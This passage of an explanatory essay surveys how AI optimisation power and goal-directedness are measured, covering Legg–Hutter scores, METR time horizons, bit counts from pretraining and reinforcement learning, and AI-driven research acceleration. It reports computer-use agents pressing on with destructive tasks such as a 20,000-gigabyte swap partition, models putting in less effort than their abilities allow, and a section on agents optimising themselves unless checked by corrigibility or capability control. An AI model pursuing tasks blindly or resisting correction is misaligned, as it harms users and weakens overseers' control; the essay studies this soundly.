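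The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its results improved but stayed well below what its abilities allowed. Telling it that the answer didn't matter made its results worse.

The score covers only the goal in the prompt, but developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be following that training. The method also assumes that a small task needs less motivation than a large one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The team also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's replies.

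*Just Do It!?* (2025) uses almost the same term, "blind goal-directedness", for a different quality, the intention to press on regardless. The study tested agents that operate a computer on tasks where the right response is to stop or reconsider, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition. On average, the agents showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 63.3 per cent, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 65.5 per cent. These findings are compatible with the results from the blocks, because a model can put too little effort into a task and still fail to check whether it should be doing the task at all.

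Both of these experiments measure only behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also examined a model's internal representations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate 300 grids with walls, ten times each. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3 per cent of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 per cent on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as we would expect if the model was responding to the task and not to familiar patterns.

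When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games. An observer who saw only those runs might wrongly conclude that its goal was to collect keys.

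A wrong move can still be sensible if the agent is mistaken about where things are. To check this, the team trained a second, small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps classified about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly and were vague about walls, but they usually put the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map.

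Some of that agreement must be luck, because one or two of the four possible moves are optimal on almost any map. Overall, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the maps, compared with about 87 per cent on the real grid, so the maps accounted for its moves slightly less well. Agreement rose above the figure for the real grid when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal. It is also uncertain whether the model uses these maps to choose its moves, because its choices did not change when the researchers altered its activity, one layer at a time, at the points where they had read the maps.

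## Comparing strength across domains

Suppose a chess player finds the only winning move four times in a row, each time from 32 legal moves. Someone moving at random would do this on average once in 1,048,576 (32⁴) attempts, so the player scores 20 bits. A chemist who picks the molecule that binds most strongly to a protein from a library of 1,048,576 also scores 20 bits. Random choice is equally unlikely to produce either result, but that doesn't mean the chemist is as good at chemistry as the player is at chess.

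The rules of chess fix the number of legal moves, but the chemist's firm chooses the size of its library. Changing the defaults also affects the two scores differently. A club player might find each of the four moves half the time, and against that default the chess result is worth only 4 bits. A routine computer filter might narrow the library to 1,024 molecules without losing the best one, and against a random pick from those, the chemist's result is worth 10 bits.

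A chess player can't do better than win. If a random mover would win a particular game once in a million attempts, everyone who wins it scores about 20 bits, whether good amateur or world champion. The chemist can always search a larger library, but the extra bits may be worth very little. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong remarked that nobody need fear an AI whose solution is 10,000 bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter gave the example of a problem where solutions are worth between 0 and 1, and half are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

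Luck also matters more in chemistry. A computer can check that the four chess moves are certain to win, but the chemist has to rely on measurements. Suppose the measurement errors are as large as the real differences between molecules, and both follow bell curves. For the molecule with the highest reading out of a million, on average half of the lead over a typical molecule comes from error. About one molecule in 3,400 really binds as strongly, so the choice counts as roughly 12 bits, not 20.

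Bits don't measure effort, as Toby's example of the identical bits and the song showed, and the same problem affects comparisons across domains. Another commenter on Armstrong's essay noted that subtraction can score as many bits as finding the true and false values that satisfy a long logical formula. Any calculator program can do the subtraction at once, but no known method solves every such formula quickly.

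### Efficient cross-domain optimisation

Yudkowsky meant his definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", to allow for such differences. A cross-domain optimiser can hit targets in kinds of problem that its makers or ancestors never faced. A tiger will chase someone who runs, find someone who hides and wait below someone who climbs a tree, but it can't cope with poisoned meat. Natural selection has produced wings, venom and brains, so it works across many domains, but it is extremely inefficient. Yudkowsky estimates that it has had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments, and says human engineers would have made far better products with the same resources.

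*Optimization* suggests measuring efficiency by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. It recounts an AI researcher's proposal to rate AI systems by their memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. That would treat the resources a system uses as achievements. Dijkstra had made the same complaint about counting lines of code as output rather than as an expense.

A commenter on that essay pointed out that, without some allowance for resources, the best optimiser is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility. Armstrong replied to a similar objection that real systems have deadlines. If an AI will be destroyed in a year unless it produces something, an exhaustive search that needs a century scores zero. On this view, the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply. It doesn't measure how good an algorithm is in general, because exhaustive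 search gets a different score when it runs for ten minutes than when it runs for ten years.

Dividing bits by resources gives strange results, because bits are on a logarithmic scale and resources are not. A random search needs about 1,000 tries to get a 10-bit result and about a million to get a 20-bit one. Its measured efficiency therefore falls 500-fold, from 0.01 bits per try to 0.00002, even though the search method is the same.

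*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the opposite kind of example. On the same task and with the same preferences, one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion arithmetic operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but Yudkowsky thinks the second mind is probably much better designed. A random searcher would need about a trillion times as many tries to reach 80 bits as to reach 40.

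Yudkowsky was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had objected that simply dividing output by resources makes little sense. Hanson proposed using a production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of all its inputs. It can be used to work out how much extra output one more unit of memory or time would bring. Yudkowsky replied that this also divides output by a resource, only at the margin. But he conceded that his own division was "handwaving", and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Some pairs of minds would then have no ranking, for example if one does better with an hour of computing and the other does better with a day.

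A partial ordering still requires us to decide what counts as a resource. If we count the money, the village idiot with the bank password has spent a fortune to get what a fortune usually buys. But the same purchases look extremely efficient if the only resource is the password, which might contain 40 bits of information.

Hanson saw the difficulty as identifying which of a system's inputs and features count as its intelligence. Wealth is an awkward case. Giving someone a million dollars doesn't make them less intelligent, so we should divide their optimisation strength by what they spend on a task rather than by what they own. Someone who can solve a problem for five dollars can still do so after becoming rich. Dividing by spending works less well in a contest such as an auction, where people often win by outspending their rivals.

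Knowledge and tools raise the same problem. A commenter on *Optimization* guessed that he could build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but only a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky answered that this was one reason he speaks of optimisation *processes*. Building a nuclear power station takes an economy and a history of science as well as engineers. His answer explains the power station's score, but not how much of it to credit to the engineers.

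Economists usually combine different kinds of resources using market prices. Yudkowsky objects that somebody has to work out what things are worth, so using prices leaves that problem to others, such as hedge funds. He adds that prices can't measure the intelligence of an economy as a whole, since a more intelligent economy might value the same resources differently, and that the available data on what intelligence is worth covers only differences between humans.

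### The Legg–Hutter score

Another approach is to keep the range of domains and ignore the resources. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. For them, an environment is anything that takes in an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game, a maze or a market. They consider every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1. The score of an agent π is

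Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), over all such environments μ

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen computer, called the **reference machine**. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 for the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments that have most of the weight.

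Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a crude learning program that records which actions have worked and usually repeats the best one. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Hutter, gets the highest possible score because it weighs every possible environment and plans perfectly. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly.

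The score is cross-domain, but it does not measure efficiency because the formula places no limits on how the agent works inside. A pocket calculator and a planet-sized computer that behaved identically would get the same score. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) acknowledges that the theory behind such agents assumes infinite computing resources.

A toy example with two environments shows that changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two agents. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in a coin-guessing game and 0.2 in a maze. Agent B expects 0.6 in the coin game and 0.9 in the maze. On one reference machine, the coin game takes 3 bits to describe and the maze takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and A has the higher weighted total, about 0.119 to 0.103. Another machine has a more convenient instruction for drawing walls, so the maze takes 4 bits and its weight rises to 1/16.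 B then has the higher total, about 0.131 to 0.125.

| | Reward in coin game | Reward in maze | Score if the maze takes 5 bits | Score if the maze takes 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.103 | 0.131 |

Agent A has the higher weighted total on the first machine and agent B on the second, although neither agent has changed. A scores 0.3 more than B in the coin game and 0.7 less in the maze, so A's total is higher only if the coin game has more than 7/3 times the maze's weight. The coin game has four times the maze's weight on the first machine, but only twice on the second.

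Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. Theorists often treat this choice as unimportant because any reference machine can run a translator that imitates another, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of a translator. But complexity is an exponent in the Legg–Hutter formula, so a 20-bit translator allows an environment's weight to change by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only simple reference machines, and expect the choice among those to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

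Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that some such restriction is necessary. For any environment, there is a reference machine that gives it a weight of 1/2 and gives all other environments a negligible total weight. To favour chess, for example, we can design a machine on which the program "1" describes chess and every other program must begin with ten zeros. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and everything else combined has at most 1/1,024. If Deep Blue earned the full reward by winning every game, it would score at least 0.5. An agent that had mastered everything except chess, where it always lost, would score at most 0.001.

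Hibbard also questioned giving the most weight to simple environments. He argued that Occam's razor favours short answers, whereas environments are questions, and longer programs are usually harder questions. Legg and Hutter had pointed out that complexity is not the same as difficulty, because a very complicated environment might give the full reward whatever the agent does. Even if Hibbard is right, the weights can't keep rising with difficulty, because there are infinitely many environments and the total weight is finite. The weights must eventually shrink towards zero, so a finite number of environments will always determine nearly the whole score.

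Equal weights don't work either. Hibbard considered the finite collection of all environments of a given size that never return to an earlier state. If these all count equally, every agent gets the same score, because past experience gives no information about the future. A useful measure therefore has to favour environments in which experience helps predict the future. He suggested describing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and setting a minimum and maximum length for the descriptions. This would make the test environments more like the physical world, but it would mean giving up the claim to measure intelligence in every possible world.

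Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that even AIXI can get a low Legg–Hutter score. Suppose that in one environment AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever. If that environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999. They also proved that for every policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. They concluded that the Legg–Hutter score is "entirely subjective".

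These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. We could require a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. An earlier attempt tried to identify a natural machine from how easily all the machines can simulate one another, but that problem has no solution. The proofs therefore show that mathematics alone doesn't determine which machine to use, but not that sensible choices would give real agents wildly different scores.

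In the same paper, Leike and Hutter proved another result, which limits Yudkowsky's partial ordering. Across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, because whenever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second. An agent with such an advantage could not rank behind the other under any choice of weights, but a partial ordering can rank agents this way only after someone restricts the domains.

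### What current scales measure

The scales researchers use for today's AI models all limit the domains to a finite set of tasks. They differ in what they compare a model with, what counts as doing better, and which costs affect the result.

| Scale | In place of the default | Ranking of results | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | How long skilled people take | Success or failure on each task | Limits on tokens and time, but no effect on the score within them |
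| Epoch Capabilities Index | Other models' results on the same benchmarks | Benchmark scores | Not counted |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Human players | Progress through the games | Actions taken in each game |
| METR's expenditure horizon | What people achieve with the same money | Size of the improvement | Labour, computing and AI use, all in dollars |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the best-known of these. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, we can write the chance that the agent succeeds as

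p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

At t = h the chance of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. The parameter b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model in late 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes. The curve through those two points has a b of about 0.58, which implies a 95 per cent chance of success on a two-minute task and a 30 per cent chance on a 20-hour one. The model's rank depended on how much reliability the user wanted, since it had the longest 50 per cent horizon that METR had measured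 but was about level with older models at 80 per cent.

Time horizons can't be added together as bits can. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. This avoids giving a system a longer horizon for repeating short tasks, but it also makes length the only measure of a task's difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, yet on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

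The differences between domains are much larger. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software, but the horizons differed in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If a model's horizons in two domains differ by a factor of 100, and its horizon in the stronger domain is 40 hours, its horizon in the other is 24 minutes. Combining the two into a single number requires deciding how much each domain matters.

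In January 2026, METR revised its task set, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. METR (2026) wrote that the revision had shown the importance of defining which distribution of tasks it wanted to measure. It had earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After the revision, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) put the current pace at about tenfold a year. Some of the difference came from models improving faster since 2024, but any such estimate also depends partly on the choice of tasks.

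Scores also become less precise when a model can do nearly every task in the test. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR found much weaker results in the same update on tasks where no program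 can check the answer. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models to be useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even within software, the amount of work a person does in an hour depends on how well they know the project. METR's testers have about five years' experience on average, but they start each task unfamiliar with the project. Someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). The essay compares METR's results with records of how employees at AI companies use the models. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours on METR's tasks. On real work, the equivalent figures were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes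 at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

The gap in that comparison shows that we can't read a horizon on METR's tasks as a horizon on office work. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the models, dates and tasks all differ. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to some likely reasons for the gap: a program scores every METR task, few of the tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalise mistakes.

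The **Epoch Capabilities Index**, from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers more ground by combining results from many benchmarks. Epoch's statistical model gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts scores from the difference between them:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The parameter *a* measures how sharply scores on a given benchmark rise with capability. Adding 50 to every C and every D changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary, as with utilities, and the ratio of two C values is meaningless. The index is least informative about uneven models, because a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at using a computer can get the same C as one that is fairly good at both.

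People sometimes convert the index into a time horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* explains that, for the models METR has tested, five more points on the index correspond to roughly a doubling of the 80 per cent horizon, so 20 points would mean a 16-fold increase. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. These conversions assume that the relationship between benchmarks and METR's tasks seen in earlier models still holds for stronger ones, but both the benchmarks and METR's tasks may be too easy to test those models.

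ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how well players cope with unfamiliar rules. The games come without instructions, so players have to learn by acting. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

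That run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The set-up is the software that connects a model to the test and manages its inputs and actions. With the standard set-up, the same model scored 70.3 per cent, less than the 79 per cent that Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so part of the 100 per cent is due to the adapted software. A standard set-up is the same for every model, but it may suit some models better than others. An adapted one comes closer to showing what a model can achieve with help, but the comparison is then fair only if every model gets equally good help. METR similarly picks the software for each model after trying it on a few practice tasks.

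Companies now often publish costs alongside scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the two models used different reasoning settings, and that Astra's score covers 122 tasks while Fable's covers 113. If the figures are roughly right, Astra ranks above Fable on that test even by Yudkowsky's partial ordering, because it scored higher at a lower cost.

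OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, is harder to rank. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, it came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Sol is nearly five times as good in points per dollar, but someone who needs the few extra tasks that Astra can do may not be able to get Sol to do them, however much they spend.

In 2026, METR introduced an **expenditure horizon**, which comes close to the production function Hanson asked for in 2008. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI and human experts would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that each 1 per cent gain in speed takes people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, but stressed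 that this figure was very uncertain.

Six AI models then tried to improve on an already fast version, each with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. METR estimated that people could have gained about 4 per cent for that money. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of some older models turned out to be noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. These models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results are a poor guide to what current models could do.

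Measuring in dollars makes labour and computing comparable, but it is again open to Yudkowsky's objection to market prices. OpenAI charges 20 per cent less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than it did for GPT-6 Astra. A price cut like that would lengthen a model's expenditure horizon even if the model had not changed.

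## The argument that powerful agents will be highly optimised

Time horizons and benchmark scores measure what a system can do, but not how much optimisation pressure went into making it. Yudkowsky and alexei argue that if an agent is very powerful, we can infer that it has been strongly optimised. They make two claims, either of which would be enough to support this inference. The *already-optimised* claim is that the practical ways to build such an agent involve strong and general optimisation pressure. The *self-optimisation* claim is that such an agent will apply this kind of pressure to itself.

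Anyone who denies the conclusion has to defeat both claims, as KANSI's imagined developers do. Yudkowsky and alexei think self-optimisation is the harder of the two to prevent. Preventing it seems to need more corrigibility (the agent lets people correct it) or more capability control (outside limits on what the agent can do).

An argument that needs only one of its two claims to be true can be fairly strong even when both are doubtful. If each claim had an even chance of being false, and the two were independent, both would be false only a quarter of the time. The conclusion would then have a probability of 75 per cent, the same as Yudkowsky gave it. But the claims are probably not independent. Developers who avoid strong optimisation pressure because they want to understand their agent also have a reason to stop it redesigning itself. If they succeeded in 80 per cent of the cases where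 the already-optimised claim is false, both claims would be false 40 per cent of the time, and the conclusion's probability would drop to 60 per cent.

### Pretraining as pressure

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which gradient descent adjusts a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord writes that OpenAI scaled up pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. He credits most of the progress to doing roughly the same thing at ever larger scales, without scientific breakthroughs. This sounds like running known algorithms on a lot of computing power.

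Pretraining text covers almost every subject people write about, and gradient descent uses all of it to adjust the parameters. If pressure on parameters counts as optimisation, pretraining is about as strong and general as optimisation gets. The claim that a system is already optimised is then true of every large language model, including weak ones, so it does little to distinguish powerful agents.

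If only pressure on the *design* of the agent's thinking counts, the relevant selection happens when engineers try different network structures and training methods and keep those that work best. Picking the best of 1,024 training recipes a thousand times over would apply only 10,000 bits of selection. Those bits may matter a great deal, because they determine how the network learns everything else.

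The argument also depends on what the pressure favours. Pretraining favours accurate prediction, and people contradict themselves in writing, so a network that predicts their contradictions gets a lower loss than one that predicts consistency. Pretraining can therefore apply strong and general pressure without pushing a model towards making consistent choices of its own. Reinforcement learning comes closer to pushing a model that way, because it rewards the results of the model's actions.

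### How many bits training supplies

The information in a token depends on how surprising it is. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so a network that has learned nothing about language needs about 16 bits to specify the next one. Learning how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits. Context makes the next token much more predictable, and Ord estimates that each token supplies only about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

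He checks this against the size of GPT-4, which he assumes has about a trillion parameters, or 30 trillion bits of storage, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That is 3 bits of storage per token. The agreement shows that the network could store that much information, but not that it learned that much.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. If the only score is pass or fail, a whole attempt supplies at most one bit. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the average is

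H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit when p is 50 per cent but only about 0.08 bits when p is 99 per cent, because an expected success or failure carries little information.

Attempts can also be very long. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition. At one bit per 10,000 tokens, reinforcement learning supplies 1/30,000 of Ord's per-token figure for pretraining. He guesses that an attempt at a software task that takes a person about an hour and a half needs a million tokens, which lowers the ratio to about 1/3,000,000.

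Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, separates the two causes of this inefficiency:

bits per unit of computing = samples per unit of computing × bits per sample

Long attempts reduce the first term, and attempts with predictable results reduce the second.

*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives totals for whole training runs. In one of the company's own experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a DeepSeek model trained by reinforcement learning, went through 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. Those roughly 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. Thinking Machines Lab says leading models pretrain on tens of trillions of tokens. At 3 bits each, even 10 trillion tokens supply 30 trillion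 bits, more than five million times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning supplied.

The lab also tested whether a small change to a network can hold what reinforcement learning teaches it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small add-on. For each matrix of parameters W, it uses

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are much thinner matrices than W. In the smallest version, called rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while B and A together contain 8,000.

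Rank-1 LoRA trains about 3 million parameters on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it did as well as training the whole model. When the lab instead trained models to imitate large collections of written examples, low-rank LoRA fell behind full training once the data exceeded its capacity. Both results fit the estimates of how much information each kind of training supplies, but they don't measure how much the models learned, since 3 million parameters could hold far more than 320,000 bits.

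*TinyLoRA*, a paper from Meta's research group FAIR, describes a method that reached 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by using reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Even at 32 bits each, those parameters could hold only 416 bits, which is too little to contain school mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the skill. Thinking Machines Lab had avoided Qwen2.5 in its main comparison because the model's pretraining data were known to improve its mathematics.

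### What the bit counts leave out

These totals are upper limits on the information available to the model, and training may use much less. A scorer that gives partial credit would raise the limit. Ord notes that a 32-bit reward could in theory supply 32 bits per attempt, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

Bits also differ in usefulness. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board may supply hundreds of bits useless for anything else, whereas the one bit that records whether a program worked is nearly always relevant to writing programs. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of capability it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models. Reinforcement learning produced those models, so it has had a large effect despite supplying a small share of the bits.

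The biggest omission in using a bit count to judge whether models are already highly optimised is the direction of the optimisation pressure. Five million pass-or-fail results in mathematics supply as many bits as five million spread over every kind of work, but only the second set could count as general pressure. We also can't tell from either count whether any of the pressure was on how the model handles conflicts between its goals.

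The counts also leave out the computing power a model uses after training. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's published results that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from 100 times more computing at the time of use. If so, a developer could make a trained model considerably more powerful by letting it think for longer, with no further optimisation pressure on its parameters. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin. It also interprets Ord as arguing that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. On that account, extra thinking time helps only because earlier optimisation pressure taught the model to use it.

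### Does self-improvement pay?

The self-optimisation claim starts from the idea that being more capable helps with almost any goal. An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to make paperclips would both do better with faster or sounder thinking, so both have a reason to improve themselves. The strength of that reason depends on how much the improvement would help the agent achieve its goal.

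*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares these returns to a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. When k is above 1, the reaction grows by itself. The first such pile, built in Chicago in 1942, had a k of only 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. For an AI, k would be how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

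He sets out the cases for a low k and a high k. The case for a low k is that many problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so w units of work might add only log(w) to an AI's ability. With logarithms to base 2, a million units of work add about 20 units of ability, and putting those 20 units back into the work adds only about 0.00003 more. Such an agent would have very little reason to keep optimising itself. The case for a high k is that human evolution didn't need exponentially more selection for each gain in intelligence, and that an AI could reinvest its discoveries in a bigger or faster brain, which people have never been able to do.

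For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If so, simple subtraction suggests that Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without that help.

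The doubling depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's methods and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds that the tasks in the index are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

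Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster. He also wrote that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

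Even an exact doubling would not tell us whether k is above 1. In a pile with a k of one half, a steady supply of neutrons from outside produces a steady level twice as high as the supply alone, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Human researchers could play the same role as that outside supply. To tell the cases apart, we would need to know whether the pace keeps rising without people putting in more work. METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

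### Claude's work on its successors

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. It uses Epoch AI's six-level scale of automation, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, or "leading", it can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above.

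*Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026) gives an example. After a data-processing system fails overnight, an engineer gives Claude the error report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a fix, reruns the system and writes up what happened.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic acknowledges that the line between collaborating and leading is partly subjective, and that having AI judge AI's work is risky. A small change in where the raters drew that line could change the 26 per cent figure substantially, because so much of the remaining work is at the level just below. The placement of the line is less likely to explain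 the whole rise since February if the raters applied the same standard throughout.

None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AI at this level would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. 吕 reports that deciding what to do was still the weakest skill of the automated "research intern" OpenAI announced in September 2026, and that people often had to step in on tasks longer than four hours.

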